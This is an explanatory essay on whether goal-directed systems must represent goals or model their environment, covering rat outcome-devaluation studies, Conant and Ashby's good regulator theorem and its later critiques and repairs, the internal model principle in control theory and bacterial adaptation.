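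A short proof applies here. Suppose that a system pursues one goal today and another tomorrow, in exactly the same surroundings, and that the difference isn't due to chance. What the system does depends only on its surroundings and its internal state. The surroundings are the same, so the internal state must differ. Any system that can change its goal in this way therefore has an internal state that varies with the goal. If it can pursue any of $n$ goals, it needs at least $n$ such states. A taxi driver who might set off from the same rank to any of 1,024 addresses needs 1,024 of them, or 10 bits. (If the address is on a note stuck to the dashboard, the note has to count as part of the system.)

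The proof doesn't establish what form the internal state takes. It could be a change in the strength of a response, as in the torpid mice, or a simple switch. An engine might have two governors, one built to run it at about 60 turns a minute and the other at about 67, with a lever that engages one of them. The lever's position varies with the goal, and one could say it represents the goal in a weak sense, but nothing compares that position with the engine's speed.

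The state does have to determine more than a fixed series of actions for the system to reach each goal in varied circumstances. A driver who has memorised "left, left, right" is stuck when a road is closed, while one who is heading for the station can take another route. The second driver's single internal state leads to different actions in different traffic, all suited to the same destination.

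A system does not always need to represent an absent goal. The torpedo, for example, needs no picture of a ship when the sea is empty. A representation is needed when the system's behaviour depends on facts about the absent goal that its present surroundings do not supply. Psychologists have a test for this dependence in rats.

### Testing what a rat expects

*Goal attributions in biology* (2023) explains that in the study of animal minds, behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it results from a mental representation of a goal state. This makes representation necessary by definition, but doesn't settle which behaviour qualifies. A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it expects the food. Or it might expect nothing and press out of a habit, formed by past rewards, of pressing whenever it sees the lever.

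Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished between these possibilities in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters then made one of the foods repulsive by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They then gave the lever back but supplied no food. Rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones.

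Withholding the food is essential to the design because, if pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. They had never received the food for pressing the lever after it became repulsive, so their pressing must have depended on a stored connection between the lever and that particular food, together with what they had since learned about the food. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

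Later experiments addressed another possible explanation, that the lever itself had become unpleasant through its association with the food. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla taught each rat two actions that earned two different foods. After they devalued one food, the rats favoured the action that had earned the other. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues used a single pole, which rats pushed one way for one food and the other way for another. The rats still favoured the direction that had earned the food that hadn't been devalued, which a dislike of the pole couldn't explain.

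The effect is not universal. In 1975, Eric Holman found that rats went on pressing for a drink they had learned to reject, and Adams got a similar result in 1980. Adams reported a possible reason in 1982, when devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. On this account, practice turns an action that depends on its outcome into a habit. Even for rats, the amount of practice isn't the only factor. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained at length on two actions for two foods still responded to devaluation, while rats with only one action did not.

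Attempts to repeat the effect of practice in people have mostly failed. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people became insensitive to devaluation after three days of pressing buttons for snacks, but not after one. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits by long training, using variants of four earlier procedures. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported that a joint experiment at four laboratories showed no overall effect of the amount of training. These failures cast doubt on how habits form in people, but they don't undermine the original finding that moderately trained rats take account of a food that isn't there.

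In a 1991 experiment, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they had eaten a new food. The rats kept pressing the lever for it unless they had tasted it again before the test. The illness had apparently changed how the food would taste to them, but they had to taste it to find out. So a stored value guided their pressing, and it could be out of date.

Outcome devaluation is therefore good evidence that some rats have an internal state that stands for a particular food and affects what they do to get it. But it isn't evidence of a reference value, because the lever might remind a rat of the pellet, and that memory might put it off pressing, without the rat comparing its present situation with a desired one.

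The overtrained rat, by contrast, keeps pressing the lever for food it won't eat, so by the psychologists' definition its pressing isn't goal-directed. Yet it will probably cross the cage to the lever from any corner and walk round an obstacle on the way. It does have the goal of getting the lever down, in the broader sense of tending to reach a condition.

### Which systems need a stored goal?

A system whose goal never changes doesn't need to represent it, as the Watt governor shows. The overtrained rat may be a living example. The proof shows that a system that can pursue different goals in the same surroundings needs an internal state that varies with the goal, but that state could simply be the position of a lever that selects one of several fixed mechanisms.

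A system needs more if there is no limit to the goals it can take on. A finite system can't contain a separate mechanism for each of an unlimited number of goals, so it has to build new goals out of parts it already has. A taxi driver, for example, can head for an address in a street built last week by combining a street name and a house number. People who plan journeys or try to square the circle seem to belong in this class. A thermostat with ten settings doesn't, because its maker could replace the dial with ten fixed thermostats and a switch.

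## Did Conant and Ashby prove that a good regulator must be a model?

A taxi driver needs an address, which represents the goal, and may also need a map, which is a model of the streets. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator, or controller, must be a model of the system it regulates.

Conant and Ashby expected their result to let someone designing a regulator for the traffic around an airport start by building a model, without worrying that the work might be useless. They also expected it to let neuroscientists start from the premise that the brain must model its environment, because it regulates its owner's chances of survival.

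The claim that regulation requires internal models has been widely influential, though Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than that. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, researchers in neuroscience, psychology and robotics rely on the theorem or on the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. One paper advising new robotics students cites both as showing that learning the best way to act entails learning a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the theorem as an argument for conscious machines, but grants "entirely" that regulation requires internal models.

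### From good outcomes to predictable ones

A goalkeeper facing a penalty illustrates Conant and Ashby's scheme. The state of the system *S* is the side the ball goes to, left or right, and the regulator's response *R* is the side the keeper dives to. The outcome *Z* is either a match or a mismatch. The good set *G* contains only the match, treated here as a save. The disturbance *D* is the kicker's run-up, which affects where the ball goes and, because the keeper watches it, where the keeper dives.

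The paper first defines a good regulator as one that gets an outcome in *G* whatever the disturbance. If $\varphi$ gives the state that each disturbance produces, $\rho$ gives the regulator's response to it, and $\psi$ gives the outcome of each response and state together, the definition is

$$\rho \subset [\psi^{-1}(G)]\varphi$$

In 2016 the mathematician John Baez wrote that he got stuck on the paper, which uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses or its conclusion. He guessed at the core of the theorem instead. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez, interprets the formula as specifying the regulator's good responses. For each disturbance, we work out the state of the system, find the responses that would give a good outcome in that state, and require the regulator to use one of them. On this interpretation the definition makes sense, and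 a goalkeeper who always dives towards the ball satisfies it.

But the theorem doesn't use this definition. Conant and Ashby mention two other measures of success, a small root-mean-square error and a low entropy of outcomes, $H(Z)$. They choose entropy because it also works when outcomes are categories rather than numbers, such as the species of fish in a trawl. They then call a regulator "optimal" if it makes $H(Z)$ as low as possible.

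They say that the two measures tend to agree when the outcome is a number, although a mathematician could devise exceptions. The heated room is one. With six equally likely kinds of weather, the room has six possible temperatures whether it has the thermostat or a heater with one fixed output. The temperatures span one degree with the thermostat and ten with the fixed heater, but their entropy is the same, so by this measure the thermostat is no better. Entropy depends on how often each outcome occurs, not on how far apart the outcomes are.

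### The proof

The argument has four steps.

1. Fix how often each state of *S* occurs. A regulator is then a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. The rule determines how often each outcome occurs, and so determines $H(Z)$.
2. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes meets a state with one response and sometimes with another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
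3. Shift some probability from the response with the less common outcome to the response with the more common one. Making two probabilities more unequal, while their sum stays the same, always lowers the entropy. The regulator therefore wasn't optimal after all. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.
4. If a state still has several responses, keep one and drop the rest. The outcomes don't change, so the entropy doesn't either. The regulator now has exactly one response to each state, which makes its response a function of the state, $R = h(S)$.

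Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator. They call it a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

For example, suppose half the shots go left and half go right, and a keeper saves every shot to the left and three-quarters of those to the right. The keeper saves seven shots in eight, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. Step 3 replaces the remaining wrong dives with correct ones. The keeper then saves every shot, and the entropy is zero.

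Conant and Ashby shorten their proof by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. A 2025 post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a broader result without this assumption, so the assumption does not undermine the theorem. The problem is that the paper's title differs from the theorem in almost every word.

| In the title | In the theorem |
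|---|---|
| every regulator | only the simplest of the optimal regulators |
| good | as little uncertainty as possible about the outcome |
| of a system | of a system whose state the regulator can respond to directly, and whose states occur with fixed or slowly changing frequencies |
| must be a model | has one response to each state, which may be the same response to all of them |

### A goalkeeper who never makes a save

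With half the shots going each way, four simple rules for the keeper give these results:

| Rule | Shots saved | $H(Z)$ | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dive towards the ball | all | 0 | yes |
| dive away from the ball | none | 0 | yes |
| always dive left | half | 1 bit | no |
| toss a coin | half | 1 bit | no |

The keeper who always dives the wrong way produces a mismatch every time, and so counts as optimal and as a model of the shots. The good set appears in the paper's account of regulation but not in the theorem or its proof, so swapping the labels "save" and "goal" would leave the theorem and proof unchanged.

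Step 3 can even make a keeper worse. Suppose a keeper misses every shot to the left and saves a quarter of those to the right. Goals are more common than saves, so Step 3 lowers the entropy by making the keeper miss every shot to the right too.

The set of good outcomes is easy to put back into the argument. Suppose that in every state, at least one response leads to a good outcome. A regulator that always succeeds must use one of those responses, and if it always uses the same one in a given state, its response is a function of the state. The 2022 post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* sets up the problem in roughly this way and calls the result correct but trivial.

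The post also wrongly claims that the result holds for every successful regulator, however complicated. A keeper could save every slow shot down the middle by using hands on Saturdays and feet on Sundays, but the response would then depend on the day as well as the shot.

We already knew that a controller has to vary its actions when no single action always works. Even with the good set restored, the theorem adds little to this except the name "model" for that variation.

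### How small can a model be?

The function $h$ can send many states to one response. For example, the best rule for the heater with two settings is low on the three milder kinds of night and high on the three colder ones, so its "model" of six kinds of weather has only two states.

Conant and Ashby's abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system. An isomorphism is normally a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, so we could work out the system's state from the regulator's. But their formula requires only that the regulator's response be a function of the system's state. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* points out that, by this standard, a constant function is "isomorphic" to anything.

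A constant response can also be optimal. Suppose the keeper can lower a shutter across the whole goal. A keeper who does this for every shot never concedes, so the entropy is zero. The function $h$ sends both left and right to "shutter", so the model is a single point that carries no information about the ball.

Diving towards the ball is still optimal and involves no randomness, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule. If "simplest" had its everyday meaning, the theorem would favour the shutter, which uses no information about the system. That would be the opposite of what Conant and Ashby wanted to show.

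At the other extreme, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth observes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator could pass on the state it receives unchanged. Such a regulator would count as a model of the system, however complex the system was, without doing what people usually mean by modelling.

The theorem also doesn't require an internal copy of the system. It relates the regulator's responses to the system's states, and a keeper who dives by reflex can have the same $h$ as one who pictures the ball's path. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* therefore calls such results behavioural rather than structural. Conant and Ashby go beyond the theorem when they say that if a regulator succeeds, somebody must have built a model, either deliberately or while improving the regulator.

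### A one-to-one world model?

Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) want a much richer correspondence between regulator and system. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, they recast the theorem as a guide to building world models, which are compressed representations of the environment for a learning system to use. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between the regulator's states and the system's. On their account, a regulator with three states would miss some properties of a system with six, and a regulator with twenty states would be a poor match for a system with three because the surplus states introduce ambiguity.

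This may be good advice for designers of learning systems, but it doesn't follow from the 1970 theorem. The heater with two settings has fewer responses than there are kinds of weather, but its best rule still satisfies the theorem. A regulator with surplus states can also satisfy the theorem, since it can leave them unused.

Alicea and colleagues themselves describe physical processes that challenge the idea of a close match. One is a pile of sand that grows until it collapses in avalanches of unpredictable size. If a system's signals reached the regulator in similar bursts, each burst would push the regulator away from equilibrium, and it could recover only if the next burst came late enough. The 1970 proof does not address this difficulty, because its regulator responds to each state separately and needs no time to recover.

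They also propose viewing intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation", in which the regulator matches the system without acting intentionally. No goal appears in the theorem's proof, so the theorem is compatible with regulation that has no purpose, but it can't be used to show that pursuing a goal requires a model.

### What the regulator has to know

Wentworth also objects that the paper changes the problem halfway through. It begins with a regulator that learns about the disturbance, but the proof lets the regulator choose a response to each state of *S* as if it could see the state directly. A goalkeeper often has to dive before the ball's direction is clear.

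Part of this is easy to repair. Let $X$ be what the keeper observes, such as the run-up, and suppose that $X$ is always enough to work out where the ball will go. The same proof then shows that the simplest optimal keeper responds the same way to any two run-ups that lead to a shot on the left. Such a keeper behaves like someone who works out the ball's direction and then forgets the run-up. It doesn't follow that the keeper actually does this, because a beginner who had memorised which way to dive for each run-up might behave the same way.

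If the run-up leaves some doubt about the ball's direction, we can replace the direction with the probabilities of left and right given the run-up, written $P(S \mid X)$. Two run-ups that give the same probabilities then get the same response. Wentworth proves this for regulators that maximise expected utility, the average score when each outcome has a numerical value. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves it for regulators that minimise entropy.

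The entropy version needs more care because the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. For instance, if a goalkeeper saves every shot to the left and misses every shot to the right, the outcome is certain once we know the side. But if both sides are equally likely and we don't know which it will be, we face a full bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If we maximize expected utility instead, we can choose the best response to each observation separately.

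Neither version fits a thermostat well. In the comments on *A Generalization*, a critic objects that the regulator in these theorems cannot sense the outcome, whereas a room thermostat controls the temperature by sensing it. The critic also objects that the theorems leave out time. The post's author suggests imagining a process that repeats at every step with no memory of the previous outcome. A heated room isn't like that, because it stays warm after the heater has acted.

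We could make the thermostat fit the theorem by letting *S* include the room's present temperature and *Z* be its temperature a moment later. The heater's output is then a function of *S*, which is the theorem's conclusion. But we already knew that, because a thermostat sets the heater according to the temperature.

Later researchers mostly treat the 1970 paper as an inspiration rather than a result they can apply. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the earlier paper's premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, repeats the complaint that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose, and tries to capture the same idea with a different mathematical theory.

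### Is it fair to require simplicity?

Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators aren't models, but they call those regulators "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reply that the theorem therefore doesn't prove what Conant and Ashby's title claims, because the title refers to every good regulator and the theorem covers only some.

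They are right about the title, but the condition is reasonable. The keeper who uses hands on Saturdays and feet on Sundays gains nothing by it. Removing this kind of variation from an optimal regulator changes no outcomes, and a regulator that has to keep track of the day of the week needs something extra to do it. Even without the condition, step 3 shows that the *outcome* is a function of the system's state.

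The condition is harder to defend when an erratic regulator is simpler to build than a consistent one. A worn valve, for example, may open by a slightly different amount each time without affecting the outcome, and making it consistent would mean fitting a better valve. But this problem is minor compared with the missing goal, since a regulator can be free of all needless variation and still fail every time.

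### Wentworth's repaired theorem

Wentworth then asks when a regulator actually has to build an internal model. The answer assumes that the regulator must store information before it learns what the information is for.

Suppose a forecaster reads some instruments every evening and leaves a coloured card for a colleague. In the morning, one of two customers telephones the colleague, whose only information about the weather is the card. One customer is a farmer, who can pay £25 to cover hay that would otherwise lose £100 in value if it rained. This is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 25%. The other is the organiser of a village fête, who can pay £60 for a marquee that would prevent a £100 loss if it rained. This is worthwhile if the chance is above 60%. The instruments can give four readings.

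| Reading | Chance of rain | Best advice to the farmer | Best advice to the organiser | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | leave the hay | do without the marquee | green |
| B | 40% | cover the hay | do without the marquee | amber |
| C | 40% | cover the hay | do without the marquee | amber |
| D | 80% | cover the hay | hire the marquee | red |

To give both customers the best advice, the colleague needs three different cards. Readings B and C can share one, because they give the same chance of rain. The cards therefore correspond one-to-one with the possible probabilities of rain. In general, if $M(x)$ is what the regulator stores after observing $x$, Wentworth proves that

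$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

This requires four conditions, and the example shows what happens without each of them.

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility. If bad advice were acceptable, the colleague could manage without a card.
2. Some information arrives early, and the regulator must keep it until more arrives. If the forecaster knew in the evening who was going to call, the card could just say "yes" or "no".
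3. The regulator stores as little as it can. Otherwise B and C might have different cards.
4. The later information can set a wide enough range of tasks. Whenever two observations give different probabilities, at least one task must call for different decisions. If only the organiser ever called, A, B and C could share a card.

The third condition matters less than the others. Without it, the cards might record irrelevant details, but they would still have to distinguish every difference in the probabilities, so the regulator would still have the model.

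Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one concerns something inside the regulator, between what it observes and what it does. But the stored state doesn't have to look like a probability. Someone who saw only an amber card couldn't tell that the chance of rain was 40%. If they also watched the colleague advise both customers, they could work out only that it was between 25% and 60%. The card is a model only together with the rules for using it, and the range of tasks limits how precise the model has to be.

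*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that such results follow from a more basic fact about statistics, and that a regulator needs to model only what affects its utility. If the organiser is the only customer, the colleague needs to know whether the marquee is worth hiring, not how likely it is to rain. A commenter on the post, apparently Wentworth, fully accepts this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" accepts it for the repaired one. The fourth condition limits this objection, because a regulator facing more varied tasks has to keep more of the probabilities to know what each decision is worth.

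A thermostat doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its task never changes and it acts on the current temperature without having to store anything for later. A taxi driver who learns the streets before knowing where any passenger will want to go comes much closer. But the theorem also requires a regulator to decide perfectly and store nothing unnecessary, and no taxi driver meets either requirement.

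## What do later theorems about internal models prove?

Wentworth's repaired theorem doesn't apply to thermostats, but a result from control theory covers devices much more like them. In 1976, the engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle. Roughly, if a controller completely cancels some kind of disturbance, and still does so when the controlled system changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

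### A heater that remembers

In freezing weather, the heated room settles 2 degrees short of its 20 °C setting. To remove this error, we can add a second source of heat, $z$, which grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -a(T - T_{out}) + k(T^* - T) + z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = c(T^* - T)$$

This makes the thermostat an integral controller, and engineers call $z$ the integrator. Let $c$ be 0.25, with time in hours. The room can settle only when $z$ stops changing, and $z$ stops changing only when the room is at exactly 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, $z$ settles at 2 degrees an hour, which replaces all the heat the room loses. At −10 °C, it settles at 3. If the outside temperature suddenly drops from 0 to −10 °C, the room cools by about 0.7 °C over two hours and then recovers. After ten hours, it is within 0.1 °C of the setting.

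The integrator counts as a model because it follows the same rule as the disturbance. The disturbance here is a constant outside temperature, and $z$ is also constant when there is no error. Anyone who knew how fast the room leaks heat could also work out the outside temperature from $z$, although the heater has no outdoor sensor.

A controller that senses only the error needs some such memory to hold a room at exactly 20 °C in all weather. If its output depended only on the present reading, it would supply the same heat whenever the room was at 20 °C, but the room needs more heat in cold weather than in mild weather. Something inside the controller must therefore differ between mild and cold weather, and must keep its value while the error is zero.

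The model a controller needs depends on the disturbance. Suppose the outside temperature swings 5 °C above and below its average every day. With the integrator, the room temperature still swings about 0.4 °C either side of 20 °C, only slightly less than the 0.5 °C without it. To cancel the daily swing completely, the controller needs a part that can oscillate on its own with a 24-hour period. Ruffini summarises the rule as integrators for steps and oscillators for sinusoids.

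### Perfect and robust

The original theorem applies to linear systems whose properties don't change with time and whose disturbances come from a system of the same kind. Ruffini notes that no equally general theorem holds for nonlinear systems without further conditions.

The theorem also requires perfect regulation, meaning that the error eventually disappears. It therefore doesn't apply to the thermostat without an integrator, whose error never disappears, or to an ordinary on/off thermostat, which lets the temperature drift up and down within a band. If any temperature from 17 to 19 °C is acceptable, a thermostat can do without an internal model of the weather.

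Regulation must also be robust, meaning that the same controller has to work if the room differs slightly from the one it was designed for. The feedforward heater works without an integrator, but it isn't robust, because it relies on an exact figure for the heat lost through the walls. The heater with the integrator brings the room to 20 °C even if the walls leak more heat than expected, because $z$ keeps growing until the room reaches that temperature.

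The internal model principle proves that a model is necessary rather than assuming it, since neither requirement, "no error" or "works in slightly different rooms", refers to a model. But it proves this only for a demanding kind of success, which many goal-directed systems don't achieve or need.

### Bacteria that adapt

Some living things come close to perfect regulation. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When it meets more of a chemical that attracts it, it tumbles less often, so it keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays high, the bacterium soon returns to its usual rate of tumbling. This return, which biologists call adaptation, leaves it able to respond to the next change.

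In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues argued that the bacterium adapts by integral control. They analysed an earlier model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, in which active receptors on the cell make it tumble. The attractant makes receptors less active, and small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups at a steady rate $r$. Another, CheB, removes them, but only from active receptors. If $A$ is the fraction of receptors that are active and $m$ is the average number of methyl groups on each, then in simplified form

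$$\frac{dm}{dt} = r - bA$$

If $r = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ per minute (round numbers for illustration, not measurements), the number of methyl groups stops changing only when $A$ is one-third. If the attractant cuts $A$ to 0.1, CheB removes 0.03 methyl groups a minute while CheR still adds 0.1. The number rises until a third of the receptors are active again, however much attractant there is. So $m$ is an integrator, and its level records the background concentration. Nothing in the cell has to represent the value one-third, which is $r$ divided by $b$.

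The model also explains an experimental result. When Uri Alon and colleagues changed the amounts of the proteins inside the bacteria, the usual rate of tumbling and the adaptation time changed, but the bacteria still returned accurately to their new usual rate. In the equation, doubling $r$ raises the resting value of $A$ from one-third to two-thirds, and $A$ still returns exactly to that value.

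Yi and colleagues concluded that robust, perfect adaptation needs integral control in some form. As with the heater, the conclusion depends on requiring perfection. Suppose methyl groups also fell off by themselves, at 1% a minute. Receptors with two methyl groups would settle at an activity of 0.27, and those with four at 0.2. The bacterium would adapt imperfectly, but it could probably still find food.

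### A version without equations

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a more abstract version of the principle, by Hepburn and Wonham, that doesn't require linear systems. In this version, one system models another if the first is a simplified form of the second and changes in step with it. The calendar clock models the seasons in this sense, because its two settings correspond to the two seasons and change when they do.

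The abstract theorem has four assumptions:

1. The world divides into an environment that nothing else affects, a controlled system and a controller.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, without responding to the controlled system.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system.

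The calendar clock fails the second assumption because someone could set it to the wrong season. A clock could satisfy all four assumptions if it reset itself whenever the room was too hot or too cold and otherwise just ran.

Baltieri and colleagues prove from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The usual conclusion, that the controller models the environment, also requires the fourth assumption, which they find hard to justify. They also point out that many controllers violate the third assumption. For example, if people keep opening doors, a thermostat has to keep responding to the temperature to hold the room between 17 and 19 °C.

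The proof relies mostly on the third assumption. If a controller runs on its own and stays synchronized with everything else, it is already a model by their definition. A heater with one fixed output also qualifies, because a system with a single state is trivially synchronized with anything. Baltieri and colleagues accept such trivial models as a normal consequence of the definition.

### Success as a set of beliefs

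Virgo and the same three colleagues drop most of these assumptions in their "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents. They consider an agent and an environment that change in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The environment then changes and sends the agent a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer chooses the good set, which contains the combinations of agent and environment states that meet the goal.

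The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of combinations, all inside the good set, that the system never leaves once it is in it. For example, suppose a room warms by 1 °C a minute when its heater is on and cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. A thermostat reads the new temperature each minute. It switches the heater on at 18 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The goal is to stay between 18 and 21 °C. The system never leaves these six combinations:

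| Heater | Temperatures (°C) |
|---|---|
| on | 18, 19, 20 |
| off | 19, 20, 21 |

Virgo and colleagues' main idea is to read such a table as a list of beliefs. An observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 °C when the heater is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 °C when it is off. For this to be more than a figure of speech, the beliefs have to change with each reading as a reasonable person's would. The proof that they do works for any set of this kind:

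1. Start with a set of combinations that the system never leaves. For each state of the agent, let its belief be the list of environment states that appear with it in the set.
2. Suppose that the agent acts and receives a reading. A careful reasoner would take every environment state on the old list, work out what each turns into, and cross out any that would have given a different reading.
3. Each possibility that remains came from a combination in the set, and the system never leaves the set. The possibility must therefore appear in the set with the agent's new state, so it is on the new list.
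4. The argument also works in reverse. Start with lists that never omit a possibility the careful reasoner would keep, and collect all the combinations they describe. After any step, the reasoner cannot have crossed out the environment's actual state. That state must be on the agent's new list, so the system is still inside the collection.

The new list may include more possibilities than the reasoner would keep. If the heater is on and the thermometer reads 19 °C, a careful reasoner knows the temperature, but the thermostat's list still includes 18, 19 and 20 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow this and treat it as forgetting.

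The set lies inside the good set exactly when every possibility on every list meets the goal. We can therefore always interpret an agent that succeeds as believing that it is succeeding, and as acting in a way that it expects will keep it succeeding.

### The doorstop

Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one includes the goal and applies to every good regulator, even a doorstop, which has one state, one action and nothing to sense. The doorstop's only "belief" is that the door is in one of the positions in the set, and this never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and say it may not be a good idea to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

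The theorem holds without exception because it counts even a doorstop as having a model, but for the same reason it can't settle the dispute over models. The Watt governor, the calendar clock and a heater with one output all have models in this sense, provided that they succeed. So if somebody points to a system that seems to manage without a model, the theorem can't show that they have missed anything important. In the proof, the agent's beliefs are just the set of successful combinations, listed separately for each of its states, so attributing beliefs to the agent adds nothing to the fact that it succeeds. Virgo and colleagues draw a modest conclusion and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model.

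The definition of success is also very weak, because the system needs only one starting point from which it never fails. A pencil perfectly balanced on its point in still air would stay upright, so the table under it counts as a good regulator of the pencil. An observer would have to include draughts in the environment to exclude the table.

In some cases, though, we can prove that the beliefs are not trivial. In any set of combinations that the thermostat's room never leaves, the heater must be off at the highest temperature, because otherwise the room would get hotter and leave the set. So the belief that goes with "off" includes a temperature that the belief that goes with "on" does not. Any successful controller of this room must therefore have at least two different beliefs, since neither leaving the heater on nor leaving it off would always work.

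The older internal model principle is narrower than Virgo and colleagues' theorem. Baltieri and colleagues prove that any controller that is a model in the control-theory sense can be interpreted as having beliefs. But sensor readings don't affect those beliefs, because the controller runs on its own. The beliefs that go with different states also never overlap. The thermostat's two beliefs both include 19 and 20 °C, and a reading of 21 °C changes one into the other, so the internal model principle doesn't apply to it, although Virgo and colleagues' theorem does.

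### Regulation as compression

Ruffini's "The Algorithmic Regulator" defines a model without reference to an observer. It measures the complexity of a record by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print a thousand zeros, but printing the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly takes a longer one. A regulator is good if the record of what it regulates is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. The difference in complexity is the gap, $\Delta$.

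The regulator contains a model if a description of it helps to describe the world. If $K$ stands for complexity, $W$ for the world and $R$ for the regulator, the information they share is

$$M = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

where $K(W,R)$ is the complexity of the two together. Ruffini proves that, given the regulated record, the probability of any particular pair is at most

$$C \times 2^{M - \Delta}$$

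where $C$ is a constant. If the gap is 30 bits and the pair shares only 10, the probability is at most $C$ times about one in a million.

The proof assumes that each extra bit in a program halves its probability. If the world produces a simple record while regulated, a long joint description of the world and the regulator is therefore unlikely. But the world must be at least roughly as complex as the record it produces when nothing regulates it. If that unregulated record is complex, the joint description can be short only if the descriptions of the world and the regulator overlap.

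Ruffini concludes that a large and lasting gap makes it very unlikely that the regulator has little information about the world. A doorstop is a counterexample. Suppose a door bangs about in a gusty wind, and a record of its positions has a complexity of 1,000 bits. With the doorstop in place, the door stays still and the record's complexity falls to a few bits, a gap of nearly 1,000 bits. Yet a full description of the doorstop takes only a few bits, so the doorstop can't share more than a few bits of information with the wind.

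The bound still holds, but as Ruffini points out, its probability depends only on the regulated record. Someone who has only ever seen a door stay still should doubt that there is a gale and a doorstop, because the absence of wind is a simpler explanation. But if they have also seen the door banging, they already know about the wind, and a doorstop explains the stillness well. A large gap therefore doesn't show by itself that a regulator carries much information about the world.

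Like Conant and Ashby's theorem, the definition of a good regulator leaves out the goal. A room held at 5 °C all winter produces as simple a temperature record as one held at 20 °C. Recording the error instead doesn't help, because a constant error of 15 degrees from a 20 °C target is also very simple.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

All the theorems so far that cover a doorstop or a fixed heater allow it a trivial or nearly empty model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from agents that can do much more. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$ with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities whose error is within some limit.

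The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$, an agent with a failure rate of 20% is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

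The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that a robot's attempts to climb an icy ramp succeed 70% of the time. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then try the ramp ten times and succeed at most $k$ times
- press the right button, then try the ramp ten times and succeed more than $k$ times

When $k$ is 6, a robot that chooses well presses the right button, because the probability of more than six successes is 65%. When $k$ is 7, it presses the left one, because the probability of at most seven successes is 62%. We can infer from this switch that the ramp works about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot or even letting it try the ramp. Repeating the questions for every state, action and result gives the whole model.

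An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little too early or too late. If the true probability is $p$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of one-half, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
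| 101 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 |

Ten attempts at the ramp have a depth of 21, because each attempt counts as two steps and pressing the button counts as one. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, but that model can still miss rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices needn't show that the transition can happen at all.

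### Why the thermostat escapes

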